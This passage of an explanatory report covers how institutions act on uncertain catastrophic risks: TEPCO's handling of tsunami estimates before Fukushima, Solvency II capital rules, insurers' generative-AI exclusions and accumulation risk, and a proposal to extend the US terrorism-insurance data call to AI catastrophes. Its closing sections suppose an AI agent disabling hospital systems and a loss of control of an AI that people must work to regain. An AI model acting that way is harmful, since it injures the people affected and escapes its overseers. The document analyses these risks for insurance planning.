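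TEPCO accepted neither of the 2008 results as a basis for construction. It considered the higher result hypothetical because it was based on an earthquake from a different part of the trench, and the lower one unproven because the researchers behind the Jogan model had not finalized it. The company asked the civil engineers' society to review the models, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*. It also looked for sediment from the Jogan tsunami and found none in the south of Fukushima Prefecture, according to a timeline that TEPCO released in August 2011. These investigations were reasonable, but TEPCO took no precautions while it waited, and the regulator did not ask for any, according to a press account, reproduced by the fishworkers' organisation ICSF, of the International Atomic Energy Agency's findings.

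### March 2011

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the coast. The tsunami flooded most of the ground around the main buildings to a depth of 4 to 5 metres, according to TEPCO's *Results of the investigation regarding tsunami arrived in Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power* (2011). The plant lost its outside power and almost all of its own, so it could no longer cool the reactors. Explosions followed at three units, and more than 110,000 people had to leave their homes, according to the Investigation Committee's *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011).

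The close match between 15.7 metres and the real flood was partly luck. A magnitude 9.0 earthquake releases about 16 times as much energy as a magnitude 8.2 earthquake, and no official body had predicted a magnitude 9.0 off Fukushima.

TEPCO's plan for a power failure was to draw electricity from a neighbouring reactor, which did not help when the tsunami hit several reactors at once. The site had no stock of the batteries, cables and power trucks that the crew needed. It had fire engines, and some staff knew that these could pump water into a reactor, but the company had not assigned anyone to do this. Water first went in about 11 hours after the site superintendent told staff to consider it. TEPCO officials told the Investigation Committee that "there'd be no end to it" once they began to assume natural disasters beyond the design basis.

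### What the courts decided

Japanese courts have disagreed about whether the 2002 assessment obliged anyone to act. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ruled for TEPCO shareholders who had sued former executives on the company's behalf. It held that the assessment had "a considerable scientific reliability" because the country's top researchers had compiled it. The court reasoned that an accident could cause the nation to collapse, so operators had to guard against even a remote possibility of one (The Asahi Shimbun, *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction*, 2022). It ordered four executives to pay TEPCO about 13.3 trillion yen, or $92 billion.

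The Tokyo High Court overturned that order on 6 June 2025. Presiding Judge Toshikazu Kino accepted that TEPCO should have respected the assessment, according to Nuclear Engineering International. But the court found that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*. It did not consider the long-term predictions "pressing data" that called for immediate measures, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court, which had cleared two of the same executives of criminal charges that March, according to the anti-nuclear group CNIC's *News Watch*.

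The district court in effect lowered the minimum likelihood that called for action because the possible harm was so great, while the High Court put more weight on how firm the evidence was. The High Court was also deciding a narrower question than whether TEPCO made a good decision. Judges may think the company should have done more and still be reluctant to hold four people personally liable for $92 billion.

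The government has escaped liability too. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled 3–1 in its favour in four cases brought by evacuees, according to the industry association JAIF. Osaka District Court followed that ruling on 2 September 2026, finding a substantial possibility that the accident would have happened even if regulators had stepped in, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026). TEPCO keeps losing such cases, most recently at the Sendai High Court in October 2026, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026). But Japanese law makes reactor operators pay for nuclear damage even when they are not at fault, so these awards do not settle whether the warning was good enough. More than 22,600 people were still living as evacuees in May 2026.

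### Acting on a contested estimate

TEPCO had a serious argument for its reluctance. A coastal plant faces many possible hazards, and scientists regularly publish alarming estimates that later work does not support. A company that built for all of them would spend enormous sums preparing for disasters that never come. Greenpeace quotes a TEPCO representative who answered an earlier warning by saying that on this approach "nothing would get built". Inquiries and courts also know which estimate came true, which makes it stand out more than it did in 2008.

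But the 2002 assessment mattered even if it was probably wrong. Suppose TEPCO's managers had given it a 1 in 10 chance of being right, and had thought that, if it was right, a wave high enough to flood the buildings would come once in 1,000 years. The yearly chance of such a wave would then be 1 in 10,000. If the flood led to core damage, as it did in 2011, that hazard alone would reach the NRC's limit. While TEPCO waited for experts to agree, it was treating the chance as zero.

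The sensible response also depends on what each precaution costs. A seawall for a 15.7-metre wave is expensive, and it might have failed against the larger earthquake that came. According to AFP's *$92 bn damage order against ex-bosses of Fukushima operator overturned* (2025), the shareholders argued for an emergency power source on higher ground. That would not have required an exact estimate of the wave's height. Batteries, cables and a trained fire-engine crew are cheaper still, and they are useful in almost any loss of power, whatever the cause. They might not have saved all three reactors, since debris blocked the roads on the site, but TEPCO could have paid for them in 2008 without deciding whether the 2002 assessment was right.

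## Insurers' one-in-200-year rule and AI exclusions

An insurer that distrusts an estimate of a risk can refuse to cover it, an option TEPCO lacked. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a 1-in-200 year, but they choose which risks to take on. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI, which produces text, images or code, from ordinary business policies.

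### Capital for the 1-in-200 year

Solvency II, the European Union's law on insurers' finances, took effect in 2016. Article 101, reproduced in *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement* by EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, requires insurers to hold enough capital to cover one year's losses with a probability of at least 99.5%. This amount is called the "value-at-risk". The calculation must include "all quantifiable risks" on existing policies and those the insurer expects to sell in the next 12 months.

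To find this sum, an insurer can simulate the coming year many times, with different storms, lawsuits and market falls each time, and rank the results. The table shows the worst of 1,000 simulated years for two invented insurers, after counting the premiums they collect.

| Rank of simulated year | Insurer A's loss | Insurer B's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | €650 million | €9,000 million |
| 2nd | €640 million | €5,000 million |
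| 3rd | €630 million | €2,400 million |
| 4th | €620 million | €1,100 million |
| 5th | €610 million | €700 million |
| 6th | €600 million | €600 million |
| 7th | €590 million | €560 million |

Both insurers must hold €600 million, because that sum is enough in 995 of the 1,000 years. In the other five years, the average loss is €630 million for A and €3.64 billion for B. The rule has a likelihood floor of 0.5% a year and takes no account of how large the rarer losses are. *What is a 1-in-200?* (Heath, Campbell and colleagues, 2009), a paper by a group of British actuaries, pointed out this weakness before Solvency II came into force.

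Article 101 sets the 99.5% level without the kind of cost-benefit derivation van Dantzig gave for his flood probability. Insurers in Britain were already calculating their capital at a 1-in-200 level under national rules. Frezal (2017), in *Insurance Regulation*, argued that the calculations behind the European requirement come from "a motley mass of conventions, sedimented practices, and short-sighted negotiations" and have no scientific basis.

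The shortage of data supports him. According to Heath and colleagues, an underwriting group at Lloyd's of London had at most 16 years of its own results in 2009, and there is a 92% chance that a 16-year record contains no 1-in-200 loss. Adding older events from the wider market could double or triple the estimate of an extreme loss. Managers might also tell an actuary to leave out the World Trade Center attacks because such a thing "can never happen again".

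More data would only partly solve this problem, because a crisis can follow different rules from an ordinary bad year. Frezal gives the example of a stock market that falls by half. Panic could then push it down by 80%, or the authorities could suspend trading and prop up the economy, and nobody can tell which from the record of smaller falls. He is right that nobody has measured the 1-in-200 loss, but an insurer with €600 million is safer than the same insurer with €300 million, whatever the true odds, so the capital can be useful even if the 1-in-200 estimate behind it is wrong.

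### Why one year is often enough

Most business insurance comes up for renewal every year, so an insurer can raise its prices or stop selling policies on the coast if hurricanes become more frequent. A port authority needs a longer planning horizon because it cannot move its port. Supervisors also have time to act, because an insurer that drops below the 1-in-200 requirement faces increasing intervention before it reaches a much lower minimum, as Skadden's *The Standard Formula* (2024) explains.

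A one-year horizon suits liability insurance less well because some liability policies cover any injury that happens during the policy year, even if the victim claims a decade later. The insurer is still bound by that cover even if it has since refused to renew the policy.

AI also changes quickly within a single policy year, so an underwriter who prices a policy in January may be covering quite different behavior by December. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the length of task AI agents can do on their own doubles every seven months. At that rate, it would more than triple in a year.

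### Accumulation and reinsurance

Insurers can bear many risks cheaply as long as the losses come at different times. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 businesses a policy that pays €1 million if their software fails, and each business has a 1% chance of making a claim in any year. If the failures are independent, the insurer expects 10 claims a year. In a 1-in-200 year, it would face about 19 claims, or €19 million in losses.

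Now suppose that all 1,000 businesses use the same AI model, and that the only danger is a flaw that would hit all of them at once. Each business still has a 1% chance of a claim, and the average cost is still €10 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in most years and €1 billion in one year out of a hundred. It needs €1 billion to survive the 1-in-200 year, instead of €19 million, before counting premiums. Insurers use the term "accumulation" for this build-up of policies that one event could trigger together.

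The likelihood floor makes the capital requirement very sensitive to the flaw's estimated likelihood. If the flaw had a yearly chance of 1 in 250 instead of 1 in 100, the rule would require no capital for it. Nobody has the data to distinguish between those two probabilities for a new AI model.

Insurers protect themselves against accumulation with reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Insurer B in the table could pay a reinsurer to cover the first €400 million of any loss above €200 million. Its loss in the sixth-worst year would fall to €200 million, and under Article 101 it could hold less capital, after allowing for the chance that the reinsurer does not pay. In the worst year, B would still lose €8.6 billion.

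Reinsurers can offer this because they cover many places and kinds of disaster. A hurricane in Florida doesn't damage houses in Japan. But a flaw in an AI model that businesses use in both places could lead to claims from both on the same day, and a reinsurer that covered the businesses' insurers would receive all of them.

Accumulation also affects how many insurers fail together. If 200 insurers each have a 1 in 200 chance of failing in a given year and their risks are independent, about one fails each year and the others can take over its customers. If they all depend on the same event, the average number of failures is the same, but all 200 fail together about once in 200 years, leaving no insurer to pay the claims.

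### Lloyd's disaster scenarios

Lloyd's of London is a marketplace in which separate groups of investors, called syndicates, sell insurance. One hurricane can cause losses for dozens of syndicates, so Lloyd's checks their combined exposure against a fixed list of imagined disasters.

Lloyd's *Realistic Disaster Scenarios* requires every syndicate to estimate its losses from eleven events, including a Japanese earthquake, a UK flood, a terrorist attack and two Atlantic windstorms in a row. Each syndicate also adds two scenarios that are not on the list and could cause it large losses. Syndicates must report on more specialised events, such as a collision between aircraft, only if the estimated loss passes a threshold.

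Like the UK government's scenarios, the Lloyd's list can be used without agreeing on the odds. But Heath and colleagues observed that insurers usually fail because several things go wrong together. A scenario with only one event misses this, though the pair of windstorms partly addresses the problem.

None of the eleven compulsory events is specifically about AI. The nearest is cyber risk, and Lloyd's was preparing new cyber scenarios in 2026, according to *EMWG*, a committee update from the Lloyd's Market Association. A syndicate worried about AI could also use one of its two free choices for an AI scenario.

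Lloyd's estimated that a comparable event, a major cyber-attack, could cost the global economy $3.5 trillion, according to Global Reinsurance's *All realistic disaster scenarios articles*. Insurers would owe only the part that their policies cover.

### Silent cover

A policy gives "silent" cover when its wording neither names a risk nor excludes it. A factory's property policy might cover fire damage without specifying whether that includes fires started by hackers. The insurer may then owe money for a risk it never priced or counted.

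Insurers discovered this problem with cyber-attacks. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026), Lloyd's ordered its market in July 2019 to make every policy either cover or exclude losses from a cyber event. The requirement applied first to insurance for damage to policyholders' own property, then to liability and reinsurance. Insurers have since made good progress and increasingly sell cyber cover as a separate product, according to the International Association of Insurance Supervisors' *Global Insurance Market Report* (2026).

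Insurers are acting earlier on AI than they did on cyber risk. In December 2025 the investment bank Evercore ISI noted that they were writing exclusions before any insured losses from generative AI had come to light, whereas they had lost money on silent cyber cover before they acted (Musselwhite, 2025, *Insurers expected to introduce GenAI liability exclusions*). But their customers may already be losing money. In 2026 one in five insurance professionals told the broker Gallagher that businesses they insured had suffered losses linked to AI.

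### The exclusions of January 2026

Many American businesses hold a commercial general liability policy, which pays when the business injures someone or damages their property. Verisk, a data company, writes standard wording for these policies through its Insurance Services Office (ISO). In January 2026 it introduced three optional endorsements, additions that change what a policy covers. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes their scope.

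| Endorsement | Policy it changes | Harm it removes when the harm arises from generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation and some copyright claims. If a shop's chatbot accused a customer of theft, either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 would remove cover for the customer's lawsuit. If a chatbot's bad advice led someone to hurt themselves, only CG 40 47 would remove cover. CG 35 08 is for separate policies that cover products a business has sold and work it has finished.

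Verisk defines generative AI broadly, as a model that is trained on data and can create "content or responses". An AI agent that wrote faulty code and damaged a factory would probably fit this definition. A vision system that only sorts good parts from bad ones might not, although its mistakes could also hurt people.

AIG, Great American and WR Berkley went further on their own and asked US regulators for permission to exclude liability for business use of AI, according to *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an opinion article on the OECD's AI site. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion is for policies that protect company directors, professionals and the managers of benefit plans. It removes coverage for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone.

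Nobody yet knows how many insurers have adopted the standard endorsements. In July 2026 the Verisk vice president who helped write them did not know, although filings with state regulators were increasing, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Gallagher had started to see them in general liability policies, according to Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*. George Lewin-Smith predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately, but he runs Testudo, which sells cover for the risks the endorsements exclude.

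Competition may slow the spread of AI exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer, told Insurance Journal that she expects some insurers to hesitate because customers would dislike such a broad exclusion, and others to cover AI for an extra premium.

Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* finds that the changes differ by type of policy. Cyber insurance is still the most dependable source of AI cover, and policies for directors and employers have the broadest exclusions. An insurer can also narrow its cover by changing a definition, which the customer may notice only when making a claim.

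### Ordinary claims and catastrophes

Insurers wrote these exclusions while ordinary litigation over AI was growing rapidly. AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to a Gallagher study cited by Insurance Journal. Patent and copyright claims made up about 23% of them, and privacy and similar personal claims another 10%.

The Verisk endorsements and Berkley's exclusion remove coverage based on the technology and the type of claim, however large the loss, so they treat an industrial disaster the same way as a libelous product description. Insurers wrote war exclusions, by contrast, to avoid a kind of event that could produce more claims than they can pay.

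The best evidence of what underwriters fear is a mid-2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association of its members. The association drew up 65 AI loss scenarios and received 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters, but only four scenarios received enough answers to analyse.

| Scenario | How likely it seemed, out of 5 | Size of loss, out of 5 | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives a professional's client wrong advice | 2.82 | 3.8 | Moderate |
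| AI malfunction stops a business's systems | 3.42 | 2.87 | Moderate |
| Self-driving car injures a passenger | 2.6 | 3.15 | Low |
| AI-designed or AI-made product needs a recall | 1.45 | 3.15 | Minimal |

The Lloyd's Market Association (2026) concluded that underwriters felt only modest concern. But they rated one loss at a time, as a share of a policy's limit rather than in money, so their ratings don't reflect how many losses a single error could cause. For example, the same wrong tax advice could reach the clients of thousands of accountants who use the same model. The association originally included two scenarios about the aggregation of losses, one for liability and one for property, but its published list marks both as removed. It kept a scenario about the systemic failure of automated vehicles.

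None of the 65 scenarios involves loss of control. They describe AI systems that malfunction, miss a defect or help a criminal.

### What supervisors and reinsurers say about accumulation

Insurers and their supervisors know that AI could cause losses on many policies at once. Regulation Tomorrow reports that Gallagher Re, the reinsurance arm of the broker Gallagher, has warned that dependence on a small number of model providers makes it more likely that one failure will trigger silent cover in many policies. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) said in July 2026 that cyber risks, which AI and geopolitical tensions increase, could cause correlated losses in cyber, property and liability insurance.

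Swiss Re Institute's *AI adoption is reshaping the risk landscape* (2026), from the research arm of one of the largest reinsurers, lists accumulation among the risks that insurers need to price and manage. The institute is concerned that an AI or digital outage could spread through supply chains and interrupt many businesses without damaging any property. It also says that data on losses is still very limited, according to Reinsurance News.

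Rachel Turk, performance chief at Lloyd's, warned in May 2026 that AI was making it less clear what cyber policies cover (Wells, 2026, *Lloyd's warns AI is amplifying evolving cyber risk vectors*). Lloyd's also judged that cyber insurance prices were falling rapidly, so insurers are charging less for cyber cover while understanding the risk less well.

The Bank of England's insurance supervisors have focused on insurers' own use of AI. *Insurance Supervision* (Truran and Khan, 2026), their January letter to chief executives, gave AI one paragraph, on problems such as inaccurate data and reliance on outside suppliers. They also planned a three-week exercise for May 2026 to simulate a market-wide crisis, but the letter did not specify the event. Australia's supervisor wrote to insurers in April about AI risks in the policies they sell as well as in their own operations.

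A useful stress scenario for AI would have to specify how many policyholders depend on the same model. According to the Lloyd's Market Association, underwriters collect little data on this and often do not know whether a customer uses AI. Truran and Khan found that a number of firms in the London market need better data on their exposures in general.

### Whether the reasons for exclusion hold up

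Insurers have told Fenwick and others that AI systems are opaque, that losses are hard to model, and that a failure could cause harm on a very large scale. Verisk's Joe Lam says that without exclusions, underwriters might refuse to insure some businesses at all.

The lack of loss data makes it hard to set a price, but insurers have sold cover with little data before. Lloyd's has scenarios for terrorism and satellites, which also have short or irregular loss records. An insurer can start with a low limit, set the price above its best guess and adjust it at each renewal.

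Correlated failure is a better reason to exclude AI, because collecting more premiums does not help if every customer claims in the same year. It justifies capping total losses from one model more than it justifies refusing a single defamation claim. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan say insurers are likely to start modelling simultaneous claims from one AI platform and to strengthen the clauses that group related claims. Private insurers may need a government to share the cost of the very largest losses, as the US government does for terrorism.

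Insurers that exclude AI still have to work out whether AI caused a loss, which is difficult. If a lawyer uses a chatbot to draft a contract and overlooks a mistake, either the lawyer or the chatbot could be the cause of the client's loss. To rely on an AI exclusion, the insurer has to argue that the loss arose from AI, so the dispute is over the claim instead of the price of the policy.

Critics of AI exclusions say they remove an incentive for safety. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* points to cyber insurance, where applicants answer long questionnaires about their security and pay less if their security is good. On this view, insurers should cover AI for customers who test their systems, keep records and plan for incidents. The article also cites the insurers who guaranteed mortgage securities before 2008 without understanding them. That history supports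 both asking customers harder questions and refusing risks that insurers cannot assess.

A business without insurance has a reason to be careful, because it pays for its own mistakes. The Bank of England's *Mind the gap* makes this point about insurance gaps in general, and adds that they can result from prudent decisions by insurers. An insurer can still reduce the risk further by spotting dangers that the business has missed.

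Neither pressure works well for a catastrophe. Suppose that a company worth $100 million runs an AI system with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of doing $10 billion of harm, and that $1 million a year of extra testing would remove the risk. The testing would prevent an average of $10 million of harm a year. But the company can lose at most $100 million, so the risk costs its owners an average of $100,000 a year, and they would save money by skipping the tests. An insurer that covers the first $100 million would also pay out an average of $100,000 a year, so it could not offer a discount large enough to change their minds. For the testing to happen, someone would have to require the company to carry at least $1 billion of cover, or the government would have to order the tests.

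Insurance cannot cover strict loss of control, which is permanent. Its likelihood is so uncertain that it is hard to count among Article 101's "quantifiable risks", and in the worst cases nobody would be left to make a claim. Insurers can reasonably exclude it, but an exclusion is not evidence that the risk is small.

### Insurers that sell AI cover

A few firms now sell policies that name AI as a covered risk. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, and Armilla, which sells insurance on behalf of Lloyd's syndicates, both offer cover for generative AI. In February 2026 Armilla and the insurer Chaucer launched a product called Vanguard AI, according to *The Lloyd's Market and AI Liability*, a page on the small trade site Agent Insured.

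Ross (2026) reported in February that Testudo, a startup backed by Lloyd's, wants to fill the gap traditional insurers are leaving. Its policy covers claims for faulty AI output, defamation, copyright infringement, leaked data, injury and property damage, according to Independent Agent. It pays only for claims made while the policy is in force, which makes a one-year horizon more realistic.

Testudo designed the policy for businesses that use other companies' AI, for example in customer service. It will not yet insure developers of generative AI or firms that modify a model to build their own product, saying that technology liability policies already cover them. But Fenwick reports that some insurers are declining to cover AI output under those policies. Testudo also promises customers that it will not conduct invasive audits. It sends brokers reports on their clients' exposure, but these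 fall short of the inspections that critics of exclusion have in mind.

These products are still at an early stage, and few businesses have them. Companies that cannot find enough cover can set up a "captive", an insurance company that they own. A captive can put money aside for legal costs and moderate losses. Without reinsurance, it does not pass the risk to anyone outside the company, so a loss large enough to ruin the parent company could ruin the captive too.

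## Terrorism insurance in the United States and a proposed version for AI

Before September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra charge, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). The attacks of 11 September cost the industry about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and reinsurers paid about two-thirds of it. Insurers and reinsurers then began to exclude terrorism, as some now exclude AI. Property developers often need terrorism cover to get a loan, so Congress worried that construction would stall.

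The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and the federal government to share large losses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, Congress intended the program to last three years, while insurers gathered data and built the capacity to insure against terrorism without federal support. Congress has since renewed the program four times, most recently until 31 December 2027.

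### Who pays after an attack

Insurers must offer terrorism cover with most kinds of business insurance, including property and general liability. The terms must be about the same as for other causes of damage, but the insurer sets the price and the customer can refuse. Customers can't refuse it in workers' compensation insurance, because state law requires those policies to cover terrorism. The government pays only if the Treasury Secretary certifies the event as an "act of terrorism". The act must be violent or dangerous, and the people behind it must be trying to coerce the public or influence the government.

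Suppose an insurer earned $1 billion in premiums last year from the relevant policies, and an attack costs it $700 million and the whole industry $5 billion. The table applies the current rules, as described in the *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) by the Federal Insurance Office, a part of the Treasury that helps run the program.

| Rule | Current figure | In the example |
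|---|---|---|
| Deductible | 20% of the insurer's premiums from the previous year | Insurer pays the first $200 million |
| Trigger | $200 million of losses across the industry in a year | Met |
| Federal share | 80% of the insurer's losses above its deductible | Treasury pays $400 million |
| Insurer's share | The other 20% | Insurer pays $100 million |
| Cap | $100 billion of losses across the industry in a year | Not reached |
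| Recoupment | 140% of what Treasury paid | Surcharges raise $560 million |

The insurer pays $300 million instead of $700 million. Treasury then recovers its money, plus a margin, through a surcharge on business insurance policies, including those of customers who declined terrorism cover. Treasury must do this if the industry's own payments total less than $58.7 billion, the 2026 threshold. After a larger attack, the Treasury Secretary has some choice about how much to recover.

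Above the cap, neither the government nor any insurer that has met its deductible owes anything more. In a year with $150 billion of insured losses, policyholders would bear $50 billion themselves unless Congress stepped in.

The program has made terrorism cover common. About 75% of eligible policies, excluding workers' compensation, include some terrorism cover, which accounts for 1% to 2% of premiums. Insurers earned about $64 billion from this cover between 2003 and 2025. The program never had to pay a claim in that time, according to *House Passes Congressman Flood's Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill* (Office of Congressman Mike Flood, 2026). An attack with a 1 in 30 chance of happening each year would have had a 46% chance of not happening in those 23 years, so the lack of claims doesn't prove that the cover was overpriced.

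Insurers still do not claim to understand the risk. In May 2026 the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, a trade body, told Treasury that terrorism "remains fundamentally an uninsurable risk". Its members can sell terrorism cover because the Act limits their losses, however likely an attack is.

The duty to offer cover also has a large gap. Since terrorism cover only has to match the rest of the policy, an insurer that excludes radioactive contamination from any cause need not cover a dirty bomb attack. By the same reasoning, a general exclusion for AI would probably remove cover for a terrorist attack that relied on AI.

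### The yearly data call

Since 2017 Treasury has required insurers to estimate what an imagined attack would cost them. The exercise is part of a yearly collection of insurance data, known as the data call, and has several steps:

1. Treasury writes one scenario and publishes it with the reporting forms.
2. Insurers register with a contractor, the aggregator, which sends them the forms.
3. Each insurer works out which of its current policies the attack would trigger and adds up the losses.
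4. It divides the total among itself, its reinsurers and the government, using the rules in the table above.
5. The aggregator pools the answers or strips out the insurers' names, and passes the results to Treasury.

Insurers had until 15 May 2026 to respond to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *2026 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2026). Small insurers skip the scenario. The aggregator is the Insurance Services Office, which also publishes the standard AI exclusions.

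The scenarios are detailed enough for an insurer to look up the affected addresses. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the 2024 scenario, in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a street corner in Atlanta. Treasury specified the coordinates, the time of day, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind.

In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and explode it over data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, destroying several. At about the same time, they launch a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. Insurers are to assume that service returns within a week.

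| Scenario | Insured loss | Federal payments before recoupment |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, 2023 | $4.3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Atlanta, 2024 | $10.1 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Newark, 2025 | $1.5 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Ashburn, 2026 | $14.6 billion | $4.8 billion |

The cyberattack causes about $12.9 billion of the Ashburn loss, roughly eight times as much as the plane. Ashburn is the only one of the four scenarios in which the larger American insurers would need federal money. In the Atlanta scenario, companies' captive insurers bear more than half of the loss. Treasury could hardly have predicted these results from the size of the attacks.

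Accounts of the program sometimes mention a much larger loss, more than $240 billion, from an attack on a nuclear plant. Treasury, not insurers, produced that estimate, using a commercial model, according to the previous edition of its review, the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2024). In the scenario, attackers sabotage Indian Point, a plant north of New York City that has closed, and the wind carries radioactive material south. The model put damage to other people's property at $240.8 billion. Many property policies exclude radiation, so the program would probably not cover much of this. The plant's own liability insurance stops at $500 million, and a separate law for nuclear accidents provides about $16 billion in all.

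### A loss without a likelihood

Treasury asks insurers how much an attack would cost, but never how likely it is. Leaving out likelihood makes the exercise possible, because insurers could not agree on the odds. The reason is that terrorists, unlike storms, choose their targets, according to Jimi Grande, a lobbyist for the mutual insurers' association quoted in *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk* (Hemenway, 2026).

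A loss estimate is enough for some decisions. An insurer can compare its estimated Ashburn loss with its capital and, if it would not survive the loss, sell fewer policies to customers of the same cloud provider. Treasury can see which types of insurer would need help and whether the cap is high enough.

To set a price, an insurer also needs a likelihood. *Dark Speculation* starts from a standard formula for the total loss over a period of t years:

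X(t) = Z_1 + Z_2 + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of disasters in the period, and each Z is the loss from one of them. If there are an average of λ disasters a year and the average loss is Z, the expected yearly loss is λZ. The data call gives one value of Z but no estimate of λ. If the Ashburn attack had a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, it would cost insurers an average of $146 million a year. At 1 in 10,000, the average would be less than $1.5 million.

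Officials can partly get around this by calculating how likely an attack would have to be for a precaution to be worth its cost. Suppose better security would prevent the whole Ashburn loss and cost $50 million a year. Counting only insured losses, it would be worth buying if the yearly chance of the attack were above $50 million / $14.6 billion, or about 1 in 290. Someone still has to judge whether the true chance is above that threshold, but that is easier than choosing an exact figure.

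Treasury has also tried to estimate the likelihood of cyberattacks, by running a risk model 10,000 times on a set of policies based on those of 61 insurers. One scenario was a ransomware worm, a program that spreads by itself and locks computers until the owner pays. The modeled loss was zero at a return period of 50 years, $3.3 billion at 100 years and $49 billion at 1,000 years. The average loss was $239 million a year, or about 6% of these insurers' cyber premiums. An underwriter could use that average to set a price, but it depends heavily on extrapolation. The most similar real attack, WannaCry in 2017, cost insurers an estimated $60 million.

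### The proposal for an AI data call

In August 2026, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) proposed that the US government run a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who studies regulation, is also the lead author of *Dark Speculation*. A month before this proposal, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) had recommended that the Federal Insurance Office prompt work on AI catastrophe scenarios as part of the terrorism program.

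Carpenter and colleagues argue that insurers rely on past losses, which barely exist for AI catastrophes, and that detailed scenarios can partly fill the gap. A well-written scenario can help people find weak points and precautions even before anyone estimates a loss. RAND has run war games about loss of control, but these games do not usually produce systematic estimates of the damage. Insurers have the staff and computers to produce such estimates, and are used to making them with their own money at stake.

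The essay also argues that the government should run the exercise, even though Lloyd's already has its own disaster scenarios, because Treasury can compel firms to take part. Lloyd's had 57 participating firms in 2023, while the federal data call had an estimated 700 or more in 2017. Repeating the exercise every year would build expertise. The terrorism program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

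The paper acknowledges that an AI catastrophe could be global, whereas the Ashburn scenario centres on one group of buildings and one cloud provider. One AI disaster could also make others more likely and start a cascade. An exercise large enough to include all this might look very different from the present one. The paper responds that much of the damage would still be familiar, since a cyberattack or an epidemic leads to similar claims whether or not AI caused it. It also notes that terrorism insurance looked hopeless in the autumn of 2001 and is now widely available.

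An insurer that can estimate the cost of a week-long outage at a cloud provider can do the same for an AI provider, as long as it knows which customers depend on that provider. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so a few scenarios would cover most of the market. Insurers often don't know which models their customers use, but a compulsory exercise would give them a reason to ask.

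The comparison with 2001 is weaker because terrorism cover returned after Congress had limited insurers' losses and required them to offer it. The data call began more than a decade later, so it cannot explain the recovery. An AI data call without a federal promise to share losses would produce information but give insurers little new reason to sell cover.

Carpenter and colleagues also say that underwriting would restrain exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. The existing data call has no step that does this, because insurers must report the loss from a scenario even if they think it absurd. *Dark Speculation* has one group write the scenarios and a separate group of underwriters estimate both the likelihood and the loss. An AI exercise would also need to ask about likelihood to have the effect that Carpenter and colleagues describe. The answers might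 vary enormously, but a wide spread would at least show officials how little the underwriters know.

Treasury has also left liability claims out of every scenario except the one in 2020, because lawsuits over an attack by a third party are hard to project. Liability claims made up about 12% of insured losses from the September 11 attacks. They could be a much larger share after an AI failure, since victims would have a developer and a business user to sue. Bad advice from AI is one of the two losses that Lloyd's underwriters rated highest, but professional liability policies would cover it, and the terrorism program excludes those policies.

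### Whether insurers could price loss of control

A reader commented on the essay that insurers had already refused to underwrite AI risk, adding, "One cannot insure what one cannot quantify." That objection applies to selling policies, whereas under the proposal insurers would only make estimates. But it raises the question of what an insurer could estimate for a loss-of-control scenario.

For a contained failure, the task would be much like Ashburn. Treasury could describe an AI agent that disables the computers of 200 hospitals for a week, and insurers could add up the claims. For a more serious failure, such as a loss of control, the estimate would depend mostly on how long Treasury assumed it would take to regain control. Insurers can estimate the Ashburn loss because they know that the cloud service returns within a week, but the time needed to regain control of an AI is one of the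 main unknowns. If costs rose evenly with time, a year-long scenario would cost 52 times as much as a week-long one, and the insurers' estimates would not show which was more realistic. Treasury could ask for losses at several durations, such as a week, a month and a year, which would at least show when insurers start to fail.

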